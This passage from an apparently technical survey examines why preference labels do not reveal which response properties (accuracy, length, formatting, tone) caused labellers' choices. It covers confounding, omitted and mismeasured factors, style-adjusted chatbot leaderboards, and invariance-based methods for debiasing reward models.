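Having to learn the factors from the text adds an ambiguity that remains even when the true factors are completely independent.

Let a be accuracy and l be length, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed. Let the reward be a, so that only accuracy matters. Now define two new factors by rotating the axes 45 degrees:

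u = (a + l)/√2 and v = (l − a)/√2.

The reward is unchanged if the weights rotate too, since (u − v)/√2 = a.

| Response | a | l | u | v | Reward from a | Reward from (u − v)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate and short | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Inaccurate and long | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | −1 | −1 |

The new factors are also independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A model can produce the same texts from them by rotating them back before turning them into text. Every text and every label therefore has the same probability under both descriptions, although only one of the two factors causes the label in the first description, and both cause it in the second, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71.

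The same works for any number of factors. If z is the list of factors, w the list of weights and R any rotation, then z′ = Rz and w′ = Rw give

w′·z′ = wᵀRᵀRz = w·z,

because rotating and then rotating back changes nothing. Whatever the true weights are, some rotation puts the whole reward on a single axis. A learned representation in which one factor explains all the labels is therefore not evidence that people respond to a single property.

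Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) attributes it to the symmetry of the normal distribution. A cloud of points drawn from independent normal factors with equal spread looks the same from every angle. If the factors aren't normal and the observed data are linear mixtures of them, the symmetry disappears, and independent component analysis can recover the factors up to scale, sign and order.

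But a text is not a linear mixture of its accuracy and length. For nonlinear mixtures, independence isn't enough to identify the factors, even when they are not normal. A construction that Georges Darmois gave in 1952 shows why. Applied to the example, it starts with any quantity that varies among responses, such as T = a + l. For each response, R is its percentile for length among responses with the same T. At every value of T, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so R is independent of T. T and R also determine the original factors, because together they give the length, and subtracting the length from T gives the accuracy. T and R therefore meet the independence requirement as well as accuracy and length do, and rescaling can give them any distributions the analyst expects.

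Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, prove that without limits on the function that mixes the hidden factors into the observed data, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they show how to construct families of them. They also find that with two factors, the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing preserves angles locally and some other assumptions hold. There is no obvious reason why the relation between a response's properties and its text should meet such a condition.

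Preference labels add some information because they constrain one function of the text, the reward. But Darmois's construction can start from the reward itself. It then produces a single factor, "whatever labellers like", that causes every label, and other factors that are independent of it and don't affect the labels. This description fits any data that a Bradley-Terry reward fits, but it doesn't explain why labellers chose as they did.

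Research on disentanglement, which tries to learn a representation with a separate number for each underlying factor, faces the same limit. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one but the distribution stays the same. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the separate factors from the mixed ones. The theorem covers arbitrary models, and the researchers acknowledge that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit, but such a method needs assumptions about both the model and the data.

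The same paper tested six existing methods in practice, training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true factors were known. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors. The images were simple, often showing a single object, and nobody has a comparable record of the true factors behind preference labels.

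*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds on these results and describes a further limit for reward models. If every labeller responds to an unwanted factor, the data can't distinguish it from a wanted one. For example, if all the labellers were tired, they would all respond to length.

Extra information, such as data from several environments, can make nonlinear factors identifiable under further assumptions.

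### Who judged which pair

Win rates may not show a factor's effect even when the factor is measured and the relevant pairs occur in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three conditions under which they do: the recorded label is the choice the labeller would make for that pair, every pair has some chance of appearing, and no unobserved confounder links labellers to pairs. The last condition easily fails when people write their own prompts and then judge the answers.

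Suppose half the labellers are experts, but nobody recorded which ones. In half the comparisons, the longer response has 100 extra words and wins 60% of the time. In the other half, it has 300 extra words and wins 80% of the time. The table gives two explanations for these win rates.

| | 100 words longer | 300 words longer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons judged by experts | 25% | 75% |
| **Real effect:** all labellers pick the longer response | 60% | 80% |
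| **Confounding:** experts pick the longer response | 90% | 90% |
| **Confounding:** other labellers pick the longer response | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate in the data under either explanation | 60% | 80% |
| Win rate with random assignment, if the effect is real | 60% | 80% |
| Win rate with random assignment, if there is confounding | 70% | 70% |

Under the second explanation, experts choose the longer response 90% of the time, however much longer it is, and other people choose it 50% of the time. Experts judge 25% of the pairs with a 100-word gap and 75% of the pairs with a 300-word gap, so the longer response's win rate is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60% at 100 words and 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% at 300 words. The win rate rises only because experts judge more of the pairs with the larger gap. Increasing the gap from 100 to 300 words would not change anybody's choice. A Bradley-Terry model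 with a weight of 0.45 per hundred words predicts win rates of 61% and 79%, close enough to the data that an analyst would probably accept it, so a good fit doesn't rule out this explanation.

### Reward, attention and habit

There is a similar ambiguity within a single labeller. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as

η + β·Δ,

where Δ is the reward difference that the labeller would perceive after careful thought, β is the attention paid to it, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first or the longer response. A 55% win rate has log-odds of 0.2, which could arise in several ways:

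- Δ = 0.2, β = 1, η = 0: the responses are almost equally good.
- Δ = 2, β = 0.1, η = 0: one is much better, but the difference is hard to notice.
- Δ = −1, β = 1, η = 1.2: the less popular response is better, and habit outweighs its advantage.

Xing proves that, for any reward differences and any levels of attention, setting η to the observed log-odds minus β·Δ reproduces the data exactly. If there are no defaults but attention can vary from pair to pair, the labels determine which response is better but not by how much. Some defaults also fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly. For example, a constant liking for familiar formats becomes part of the score.

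This matters most for endorsed reasons. A subtle factual error may have almost no effect on the label because few people notice it, even though nearly everyone would reject the response if they noticed the error. More labels of the same kind would only measure that small effect more precisely.

### Prediction without attribution

Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether an ambiguity matters. Let f be what someone could learn from unlimited data, and g what they want to know. The data are sufficient to determine g if any two explanations with the same f also have the same g.

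Predicting labels on new comparisons drawn in the same way passes this test. Here g is the set of win rates for pairs that occur, which is exactly what the data reveal. The prediction doesn't depend on what the factors are called or how the reward is divided among them. It stays correct despite a hidden confounder, as long as the same kinds of labellers keep judging the same kinds of pairs.

When accuracy and length are perfectly correlated, comparison data alone cannot show which one caused the labels, because no pair differs in length but not in accuracy. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) on accuracy and length give the same predictions for every pair in the data. But adding a hundred empty words to one of two equally good answers would leave its win rate at 50% under the first weights and raise it to 73% under the second.

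Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons doesn't show which factor it learned, because the kinds of pairs missing from the training set are also missing from the test set. A model that learned to reward accuracy and one that learned to reward length will get the same score. The difference may appear only after a language model trained against the reward starts writing long, wrong answers.

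## Adjusting for factors that can be measured

When accuracy and length always differ together, no analysis of passively collected comparisons can separate their effects. In most datasets they only tend to differ together, so an analyst who can measure both may be able to estimate what each contributes. The analyst names the factors, scores every response on each one, takes the difference within each pair and fits a logistic regression of the label on the differences. In the running example, this estimates the weights w_A and w_L. Of the ways to look for label-causing factors, this one takes the least work because it needs no new labels or edited responses.

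The fitted w_L describes how the odds change with the length gap among pairs with the same accuracy gap. Interpreting it as the effect of making a response longer requires further assumptions.

### The assumptions behind a causal reading

Stated for factors instead of whole texts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions become four assumptions.

- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice that the labeller would make if shown that pair. This fails if the choice also depends on, say, the pair that the labeller judged just before.
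- No unmeasured confounding: among labellers with the same recorded characteristics, the pairs that people see are unrelated to how they would choose.
- Latent sufficiency: the factors carry everything about the responses that affects the choice. Swapping a response for another with the same factor values would leave its win rate unchanged.
- Overlap: for each type of labeller, every relevant combination of factor values has some chance of occurring.

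Write z and z′ for the factor values of responses y and y′, and c for the recorded characteristics of the labeller. Under the four assumptions,

P(a labeller of type c would choose y over y′) = P(label favours y | z, z′, c).

The left side is what would happen if someone showed this pair to such a labeller, and the right side is a frequency in the data. They are equal even if neither text appears in the dataset.

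The proof uses each assumption once. Latent sufficiency lets the analyst replace the two texts with their factor values. Without unmeasured confounding, the type-c labellers who saw a pair with those values are representative of all type-c labellers. Consistency means that the labels they gave are the choices they would make when shown such a pair. Overlap guarantees that such labellers exist, so the right side isn't 0/0.

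In the earlier example of experts and other labellers, the analyst can use the recorded c to calculate each group's win rates separately, then average the two groups equally. This gives the win rates that random assignment would have produced.

The analyst finds the effect of length alone by comparing the right side at two lengths with accuracy unchanged. This is the direct effect of length, because all the other listed factors are held fixed. The weight w_L summarises it well only if the weighted sum describes the labellers well. The weighted sum also reduces the overlap needed, since it predicts win rates for combinations that never occur, but those predictions depend on the formula being right.

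Dataset builders can make some of the assumptions hold by design. If a platform assigns pairs to labellers at random, nothing about the labellers can be confounded with the pairs. But the longer response in a pair is still usually the more accurate one, so random assignment doesn't separate length from accuracy. Latent sufficiency is the hardest assumption to defend, because it requires that no factor outside the analyst's list matters.

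### The price of correlated factors

Overlap can hold in principle while the informative pairs are rare. Suppose the analyst rescales the accuracy and length gaps to have a standard deviation of 1, and most win rates are near 50%. With n comparisons and a correlation of r between the gaps, the variance of each fitted weight is then about

4 / (n(1 − r²)).

The table shows how many comparisons are needed for a standard error of 0.05. At that precision, a weight of 0.1, which raises a 50% win rate to 52.5%, is two standard errors from zero.

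| Correlation r | Variance multiplier, 1/(1 − r²) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,600 |
| 0.63 | 1.7 | 2,700 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8,400 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 80,000 |

A dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, the size of HelpSteer3, would be ample if the correlation between two factors were 0.9, but too small if it were 0.99. With more than two factors, r² becomes the share of one factor's variance that the others together can predict, and it can be high even when every pairwise correlation is low. For example, if a response's length is the sum of ten independent, equally variable parts, length has a correlation of 0.32 with each part, yet the ten parts together determine it completely.

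These figures apply when the analyst has the factor scores. A reward model has to infer the factors from the text, so correlation between them can do more harm. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with truthfulness and instruction-following on the public UltraFeedback dataset, a training correlation of 0.9 lowered accuracy by nearly seven points on comparisons where the correlation was reversed. At that correlation, a regression on the two scores would have needed about five times as much data to be as precise as with uncorrelated scores, and collecting that much data is often feasible.

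Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment removes overlap. It uses HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some people asked for help and others tried to provoke harmful answers. The labeller's aim, helpfulness or harmlessness, affects both the prompts and the choices, so it is a confounder, but one the analyst can record. They varied how closely the aim was tied to the kind of prompt in the training data, then tested on mismatched cases, such as someone who cares about harmlessness judging answers to an ordinary request for help.

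The study compares three reward models. The base model takes the labeller's aim as one more input. The multihead model has shared layers followed by a separate output for each aim, so the aim always determines which output is used. The adversarial model adds a second network that is trained to predict the aim from the shared layers, while those layers are trained to make its predictions fail. This is meant to remove features of the prompt that merely reveal who wrote it, so that what the model learns about each aim carries over to other prompts.

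When labellers' aims matched the kind of prompt in every training comparison, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, barely better than chance. They had to extrapolate because they had no examples of a labeller with one aim judging the other kind of prompt. An adversarial penalty can make better use of a few mismatched cases but can't replace them, so collecting some is the more dependable fix.

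### Factors left out

An analyst who leaves out a factor credits its effect to whatever goes with it. Suppose the fit includes length but not accuracy, and each extra hundred words comes with b extra points of accuracy. Then approximately

fitted w_L = w_L + w_A·b.

If the true weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for length, and b = 0.5, the estimated weight for length is about 0.5. This is omitted-variable bias, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

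The Chatbot Arena leaderboard provides a real example. The leaderboard ranks chatbots by fitting a strength β to each one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the team then running the site, describes how they added style features to the fit:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f·Δ_f,

where Δ_f is the difference between the two answers on feature f and γ_f is its weight. They divided each difference by the sum of the two values before standardising it. A gap of 20 tokens (word pieces) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. With only formatting features in the fit, lists had a weight of 0.111. Once the team added length, the weight on lists fell to 0.031 and length got 0.249. By the formula above, the drop of 0.080 implies that each unit of difference in lists came with about 0.32 units of difference in length.

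In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) similarly analyzed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare chatbots. The table shows how the odds of winning change when the difference in a feature rises by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
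| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The last column comes from the 127,000 votes with complete measurements, but the change of sample explains little of the drop. On those votes alone, the estimate for bold text was +20.4% before the team added length and language. The differences are also modest in practice, since an 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate to 52.6%. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading either of the first two columns as a feature's own contribution, and the same caution applies to the last column if the list of features is still incomplete. Even the most stable language feature, a measure of varied vocabulary at +16.8%, could be a proxy for something unmeasured, such as how carefully the answer addresses the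 question.

Both analyses include a separate strength for each chatbot, which controls for any quality that is constant across a chatbot's answers but not for variation from one answer to the next. A chatbot may write longer and better answers when it knows more about the topic or, as LMSYS suggests, when it explains its reasoning step by step. An unmeasured quality with a weight of 1 would need to rise by only about a quarter of a unit per unit of length to account for the whole length weight of 0.249.

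In logistic regression, leaving out a factor can also change the other weights even when it is unrelated to the other factors. Suppose length has a weight of 1 per hundred words, and the responses in every pair differ by a hundred words. Humour, which nobody has measured, adds 2 to the longer response's advantage in half the pairs and subtracts 2 in the rest. The longer response wins 95% of the time when humour helps it and 27% of the time when humour hurts it, for an average of 61%. A fit without humour gives length a weight of 0.45. That weight predicts the average win rate correctly, but an analyst who compares it with the weight from another dataset, where the fit includes humour, could wrongly conclude that labellers in the first dataset care less about length.

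### Factors scored with error

A program can count words, but accuracy usually needs a judge, and that judge is increasingly a language model. If its scores contain random error, the regression underestimates the weight on accuracy and gives part of the effect to any measured factor that is correlated with accuracy. Let λ be the share of the variance in the measured accuracy gap that reflects real differences, and r the correlation between the true accuracy gap and the length gap. If accuracy has a true weight of 1 and length has none, ordinary linear regression gives

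fitted w_A = λ(1 − r²) / (1 − λr²) and fitted w_L = r(1 − λ) / (1 − λr²).

Logistic regression behaves similarly when effects are small. The table shows the result when 80% of the variance is real.

| Correlation r | Fitted weight on accuracy | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

When length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.9, length seems to matter more than accuracy, although it has no effect. A larger dataset would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Correlation is more dangerous than the variance formula suggests, because the estimated weight moves to whichever factor is easier to measure.

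If the judge's errors depend on another factor, they can bias that factor's weight in the opposite direction. Suppose labellers reward only accuracy, and the judge's score is the true accuracy plus 0.3 points per hundred words. The reward then equals the score minus 0.3 points per hundred words, so the regression gives length a negative weight, as if labellers disliked it. To catch such errors, an analyst can have people carefully score a sample of responses and check whether the judge's mistakes vary with length or any other factor in the fit.

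*Sentiment Control*, by Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), shows how hard it can be to know what an AI judge has measured. Arena had a version of Google's Gemini sort answers into five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive, and added tone and emoji count to its regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to requests such as "Roast me". Labellers may therefore respond to whether the tone suits the request, which a score for tone alone doesn't capture. Gemini also read the user's messages, although it was told to ignore them, so a cheerful user could have raised an answer's score. Arena calls the analysis observational and notes that positive answers may also be better ones.

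### Adjusting for a consequence

The danger of omitted factors might suggest adjusting for everything measurable, but some adjustments create bias. Suppose background detail (D) and worked steps (S) vary independently, each adds to a response's length, and labellers value only the steps:

L = D + S, and reward = S.

Without length in the regression, background detail correctly gets a weight of zero. Adding length while leaving the worked steps unmeasured gives length a weight of +1 and background detail a weight of −1, since S = L − D. Labellers then appear to reward length and penalise detail, though neither affects their choices. This happens because, if two answers are equally long, the one with more background must have fewer worked steps.

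Length is a consequence of detail here, so holding it fixed changes which responses the analyst compares. Even with no unmeasured factor, the adjustment would give detail's direct effect, not its total effect. The analyst can't learn from the adjustment formula which variables are consequences and has to know how the responses arose. Drawing a causal graph before fitting a model can make that knowledge explicit.

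Splitting the data by something the answers influence, such as conversation length, raises the same difficulty. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text had a much weaker association with votes in conversations of several turns than in shorter ones. Users decide whether to continue partly because of the answers they have seen, so the two groups of conversations differ in other ways. The weaker association therefore doesn't by itself show that bold text loses its appeal once people read more, and the team treats the difference as descriptive.

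Some features also can't realistically stay fixed while others change. The French study included the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number. This ratio falls as a text grows because common words repeat. The length weight in the full model therefore refers to making an answer longer without lowering the ratio, which would require unusually many new words. The ratio's own estimate was −26.3%, which the team advises against interpreting as a response to vocabulary.

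### What a style-adjusted ranking measures

Leaderboard operators adjust for style mainly to rank chatbots, so they are interested in the strengths β. In the 2024 analysis, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. These ranks depended on which features were included. Claude 3 Opus came 14th with an adjustment for length alone and 8th with one for formatting alone. In the French data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

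An adjusted ranking estimates how voters would rank the chatbots if their answers matched on the listed features and were otherwise unchanged. Whether this is closer to "substance" depends on what those features contribute to an answer. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' choices between medical answers, includes the presence of citations in what it calls a confounder analysis of presentation. But a clinician may prefer an answer with citations because they help in checking the advice, and adjusting for them would then remove a good reason for the choice. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

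Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings with external benchmarks to test whether adjustment brings them closer to capability, and found no evidence that it does. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side to show how much the order depends on style. This is sounder than treating either ranking as the true one.

A style adjustment may also not transfer from one task to another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently for answers based on web search, and returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit by default. In May 2026 it added two non-style features for votes collected within ongoing chats. One corrects for an advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The position feature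 is easier to interpret, because if the site assigns sides at random, no property of the answers can explain its weight. The company feature is more ambiguous, because a model may continue its own company's earlier turns more coherently, which would make part of the advantage a real difference in quality.

### Features mined from preference data

These analyses all start from factors that someone thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead generates the list of factors from the data. The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each difference using a few features from a larger set, typically about four of 32. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs with high values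 and describes what distinguishes the responses. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature predicts the label, with the difference in word count held fixed.

Across seven datasets, this approach found preferences that few people would have thought to test. On Arena data, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. On the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points.

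The sustainability result needs careful interpretation because it probably reflects an omitted factor, relevance. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A dislike of environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels might nonetheless give lower scores to sustainable options, even for users who ask for them.

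Movva and colleagues state that they can't be sure their features affect people's choices, and several details of the method support that caution. On average, the features recover 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance, so they miss about a third of the predictable signal and latent sufficiency fails. The main regression takes one feature at a time and controls only for length, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effects of others that occur with it, as in the first column of the French table. The team checked one result further, a 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual content. The penalty remained when they adjusted for refusals and, separately, when they dropped every pair with an explicit refusal.

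Correctness is especially hard to adjust for. The team filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, in part because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. On such questions, the method could find features that correlate with correct answers, such as a confident tone, but it could not adjust for correctness itself.

The descriptions add another source of error. To check them, the team had a language model judge, from the description alone, which response in a pair had more of the feature. They kept descriptions whose judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values across 300 pairs. With a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. A description can therefore pass and still capture only a small part of what the feature responds to.

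The length control may also be incomplete. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a similar measure for choices made by language models and specifies a linear control for length. If the difference between 50 and 150 words affects judges' choices but the difference between 1,050 and 1,150 does not, a linear control misses part of the effect of length, and the measure attributes that part to features correlated with length.

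Mining supports stronger conclusions about the reward model. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 Arena comparisons in which people had chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the changed labels scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. This intervention on the training data shows that those labels had shaped the scores. It doesn't show which property of the unsafe answers led people to choose them, but the researchers didn't need to know that to make the repair.

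The method's first two steps use only the responses, so researchers can also use them to check overlap before paying for labels. If the paired answers in a dataset never differ on a value, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment prompted one model for answers with diverse values. The PRISM pairs differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage, and the Community Alignment pairs mostly in content and values.

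### Clicks, copies and upvotes

Comparisons from paid labellers are expensive, so some developers would like to learn from what users do anyway. Wang, Pan and colleagues propose CausalRM, a method for training reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes that addresses two problems. First, some of the feedback is wrong, as when a user clicks by mistake. CausalRM models how such errors arise and changes the training loss to cancel them on average. Second, users tend to respond only when they feel strongly, so the answers that receive feedback aren't typical of all answers.

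For the second problem, the method uses propensity scores, estimates of the probability that a response receives feedback. It weights each piece of feedback by the inverse of that probability. Suppose users react to 20% of jokes and 5% of factual answers. With 1,000 of each, the data contain 200 reactions to jokes and 50 to factual answers. Weighting each joke reaction by 5 and each factual-answer reaction by 20 makes both groups count as 1,000 again. The correction works if the recorded properties of a response explain who reacts. If delighted users react more often than disappointed users to the same answer, the weights don't remove the bias.

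*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* also notes that a lack of feedback isn't a clear sign of dislike. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have been satisfied just to read it.

These methods use causal inference to estimate all users' preferences from the feedback of those who give it. Finding which property of a response caused a preference is a different task. If long answers are usually the accurate ones, reweighting the feedback doesn't change that, so a reward model trained on perfectly corrected feedback can still learn to reward length.

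## Comparing several environments

Adjusting for quality works only if the analyst can measure it well, and more comparisons from the same source don't solve the problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's reliance on an unwanted feature to two properties of the data distribution. Winning responses may have more of the feature on average, and the feature may be correlated with others that labellers value.

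Data from a second source may help. If quality causes the label, its relation to the label should stay the same when the responses come from different models. Length's relation to the label may change, because it depends on whether those models write more when they have more to say. Several methods look for factors whose relation to the label stays the same when the environment changes in this way.

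### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a statistical test for measured features. For every subset S of the features, including the empty one, the analyst asks whether the outcome depends on S in the same way in every environment. In the linear version, the model for environment e is

Yᵉ = μ + γ·Xᵉ + εᵉ,

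where Y is the outcome, X is the list of features, and the weights γ are zero for features outside S. A subset passes if one set of weights and one noise distribution fit all the environments, with noise that is independent of the features in S. The distribution of the features themselves may change freely.

The method returns only the features that appear in every passing subset. If the true causes produce the outcome in the same way in every environment, the set of those causes passes, so the method drops any feature that isn't a cause. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that the returned list contains only causes. With a single environment, the empty subset passes automatically, so the method returns an empty list and identifies no causes.

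To apply this to preference labels, let Q and L be the differences in quality and length within a pair. Q has a standard deviation of 1, and n is independent noise with the same standard deviation. In setting A, L = Q + n, because the source models write more when they know more. In setting B, L = −Q + n, because the models pad their answers when they know little. If the reward difference equals Q, its slope on length alone is

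cov(Q, L) / var(L) = 1/2 in setting A and −1/2 in setting B,

while its slope on quality is 1 in both.

If the two responses appear in random order, the first one wins half the time in every setting, so the empty subset always passes and the method can never return any factors. The analyst can avoid this by listing the longer response first. That order depends on the responses and not on the label, so the true causes still pass.

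The table compares labellers who care only about quality with labellers who also like length, for whom the reward difference is Q + 0.5·L. The first row gives the longer response's win rate, and the other rows give the slopes of the reward difference.

| Features in the fit | Only quality matters: A | Only quality matters: B | Labellers also like length: A | Labellers also like length: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
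| None | 62% | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| Length | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Quality | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Quality and length | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |

When only quality affects the labels, two subsets pass: quality alone, and quality with length. Only quality is in both, so the method returns quality. When labellers also like length, only the subset with both features passes, so the method returns both. Length then causes the labels too, and its effect is as stable as that of quality. A developer therefore can't learn from comparing environments that labellers' taste for length is unwanted.

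A second environment can also expose errors in measuring quality. Suppose labellers care only about quality, but the analyst measures it with a judge's scores in which 20% of the variance is noise. A regression on the score and length gives length a weight of +0.17 in setting A, which could be mistaken for a mild preference for long answers. In setting B the weight is −0.17, whereas a real and stable preference would have the same sign in both settings.

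If settings A and B had the same relation between quality and length, every subset would pass and the method would identify no causes. Adding a setting that disturbs only a feature unrelated to everything else would not help. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with normal noise, one additional setting is enough to identify all the causes if it randomly disturbs every feature at once.

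In simulations of 100 causal structures, the method kept false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method exceeded that level, with error rates that reached 40% or more. Because it is cautious, however, it was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 structures. It also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the features and the outcome, although an extension allows for some. In preference data, an unmeasured aspect of quality could easily violate this assumption. If no subset passes as a result, the method returns nothing and so makes no false claim.

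### Invariant risk minimisation

Reward models learn their features from text, so no one can list the subsets to test. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) adapts the idea to this case. A model computes a representation Φ from the text and applies weights β to it. Training minimises the average prediction error across environments, under the condition that the same β is the best choice for Φ in each environment separately:

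minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(Φ, β) over Φ and β, subject to β minimising Rᵉ(Φ, ·) for every e,

where Rᵉ is the prediction error in environment e. In the example where only quality matters, a representation that contains only length violates the condition because its best weight changes sign. A representation that contains quality satisfies it. In practice, developers replace the condition with a penalty on the gradient of Rᵉ with respect to β, which is zero when no small change in the weights would reduce the error in that environment.

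Invariant causal prediction drops a feature when data from the environments leave it unclear whether the feature causes the label. Invariant risk minimisation keeps any feature that improves prediction and appears stable across the training environments, so it may keep length if length and quality have the same relation in all of them.

Invariant risk minimization can require many environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. It assumes unlimited data from E environments. If the observed data are a linear mixture of the features, then under mild conditions the method finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features when E is greater than d. When E is d or less, the method's best solution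 also uses environmental features.

An example with two unwanted features and two environments shows why. The table gives the winning response's average advantage on each feature, in units of the feature's noise.

| | Quality | Length | Lists | Length + lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environment B | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Length and lists each have a different relation to the label in the two environments, but their sum has the same relation in both. Quality alone predicts the winner 69% of the time, the sum alone 76%, and the two together 81%. All three predictors satisfy the invariance condition, so the method selects the one that uses both quality and the sum. A third environment in which the sum had a different relation to the label would rule out the predictors that use it. With ten unwanted features, the analyst would need at least eleven environments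 that differ in enough ways, so eleven chatbots with the same house style would be little better than one.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports more encouraging results: two environments were often enough in its experiments. However, its theorem for the linear case requires the number of environments to grow with the number of parameters in the representation. The paper offers no guarantee for nonlinear mixtures, which are the relevant case for text.

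For that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalised condition but still fails on new data. The predictor ignores the environmental features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than 4 training examples in a million. In a sufficiently distant environment where the unwanted correlations reverse, it can be wrong about 97% of the time. A low penalty therefore doesn't prove invariance, though the construction doesn't show that training would find such a predictor.

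The practical, penalised version of invariant risk minimization has also failed on simple problems. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that it can miss natural invariances even when it has the full distributions instead of samples, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training on pooled data. Sampling error makes these problems worse. A developer who trains a reward model this way should therefore test it on an environment not used in training.

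### Using a bias marker

Ng and colleagues take a different approach to learned factors in their CARD method. They use a bias marker, an observed variable such as word count or the presence of a flattering phrase, to stand in for an unwanted factor. They then treat responses with different marker values as if they came from different environments.

Their first theorem divides the latent factors into a block Z_C that is independent of the marker S and a block Z_S that depends on it. They assume that an invertible function g turns the factors into text. They also assume sufficient variability, which means that any event that depends on Z_S has a different probability for at least two values of S. Now suppose a learned model reproduces the joint distribution of text and marker, and one part of its representation, Ẑ_C, has as many dimensions as Z_C and is independent of S. Under these assumptions,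 Ẑ_C is an invertible function of Z_C, a property called block identifiability.

1. The true and learned factors both determine the text and can be recovered from it, so each learned factor is a function of the true ones. Write Ẑ_C = ψ(Z_C, Z_S).
2. Because Ẑ_C is independent of the marker, the probability that it falls in any given region is the same for every marker value.
3. Suppose that ψ depends on Z_S. Then for some region, whether Ẑ_C falls in it depends on Z_S. By sufficient variability, the probability of this event differs between two marker values, which contradicts step 2.
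4. Ẑ_C is therefore a function of Z_C alone. Since the whole map from true to learned factors is invertible, so is this part.

The variability assumption can fail even when the distribution of flattery differs with the marker. Suppose flattery has four levels, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% when the marker is absent and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% when it is present. Flattery is then at its lowest or highest level 50% of the time in both cases, so a representation could encode whether flattery is at one of these extremes and still be independent of the marker.

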